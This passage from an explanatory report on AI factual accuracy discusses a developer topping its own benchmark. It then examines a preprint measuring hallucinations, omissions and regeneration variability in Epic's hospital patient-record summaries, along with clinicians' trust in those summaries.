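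A developer can also design the test that ranks its own models. The journalism network Hacks/Hackers points out in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* that Google both created the benchmark and came first on it. The result may still be right, since Google's models also lead on two of the three measures in Artificial Analysis's test, which Google didn't write. But a ranking is more convincing when the people who chose the questions, set the prompts and marked the answers have no model of their own in it.

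### Summaries of patient records

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who evaluated Epic IP Insights in a group of seven hospitals. The tool is built into the hospitals' electronic record system and summarises a patient's notes for the doctor. The task is closed-domain, so a summary should contain only what the record supports.

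The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters and split each one into small factual claims. They developed an automated hallucination detector on 30 of the summaries and tested it on another five, where it agreed with doctors on 96.95 percent of the 295 claims. In the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79 percent of 40,452 claims as hallucinations.

A typical summary contained about 60 claims, so doctors would have received an average of about seven flagged claims per summary. The detector disagreed with the doctors on about 3 percent of claims in the small test. If it erred as often on the rest, the true rate could be between roughly 9 and 15 percent. A rate per claim also gives a wrong drug the same weight as a wrong date, even though the wrong date may not harm the patient.

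The tool drew on an average of only 5.8 percent of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes repeat one another and a good summary leaves most of them out, so Yesil Science goes too far in calling this cherry-picking. But a doctor can't tell from the summary whether the tool skipped a copy of yesterday's note or the only mention of an allergy. Leaving out the allergy would not count as a hallucination, so the 11.79 percent figure doesn't include omissions that could mislead her.

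The summaries also changed when the tool wrote them again, and 37.9 percent of 385 regenerated pairs had the same meaning. What a doctor learns about a patient therefore depends partly on which version she reads. The differences aren't necessarily errors, since two different summaries of one record can both be accurate.

In a survey of clinicians, 97.8 percent found the tool easy to use, and 45.9 percent were comfortable relying on its output with little verification. There were about seven flagged claims per summary, so clinicians had good reason to check the output. Checking takes time, however, and only 45.3 percent expected the tool to make their work more efficient.
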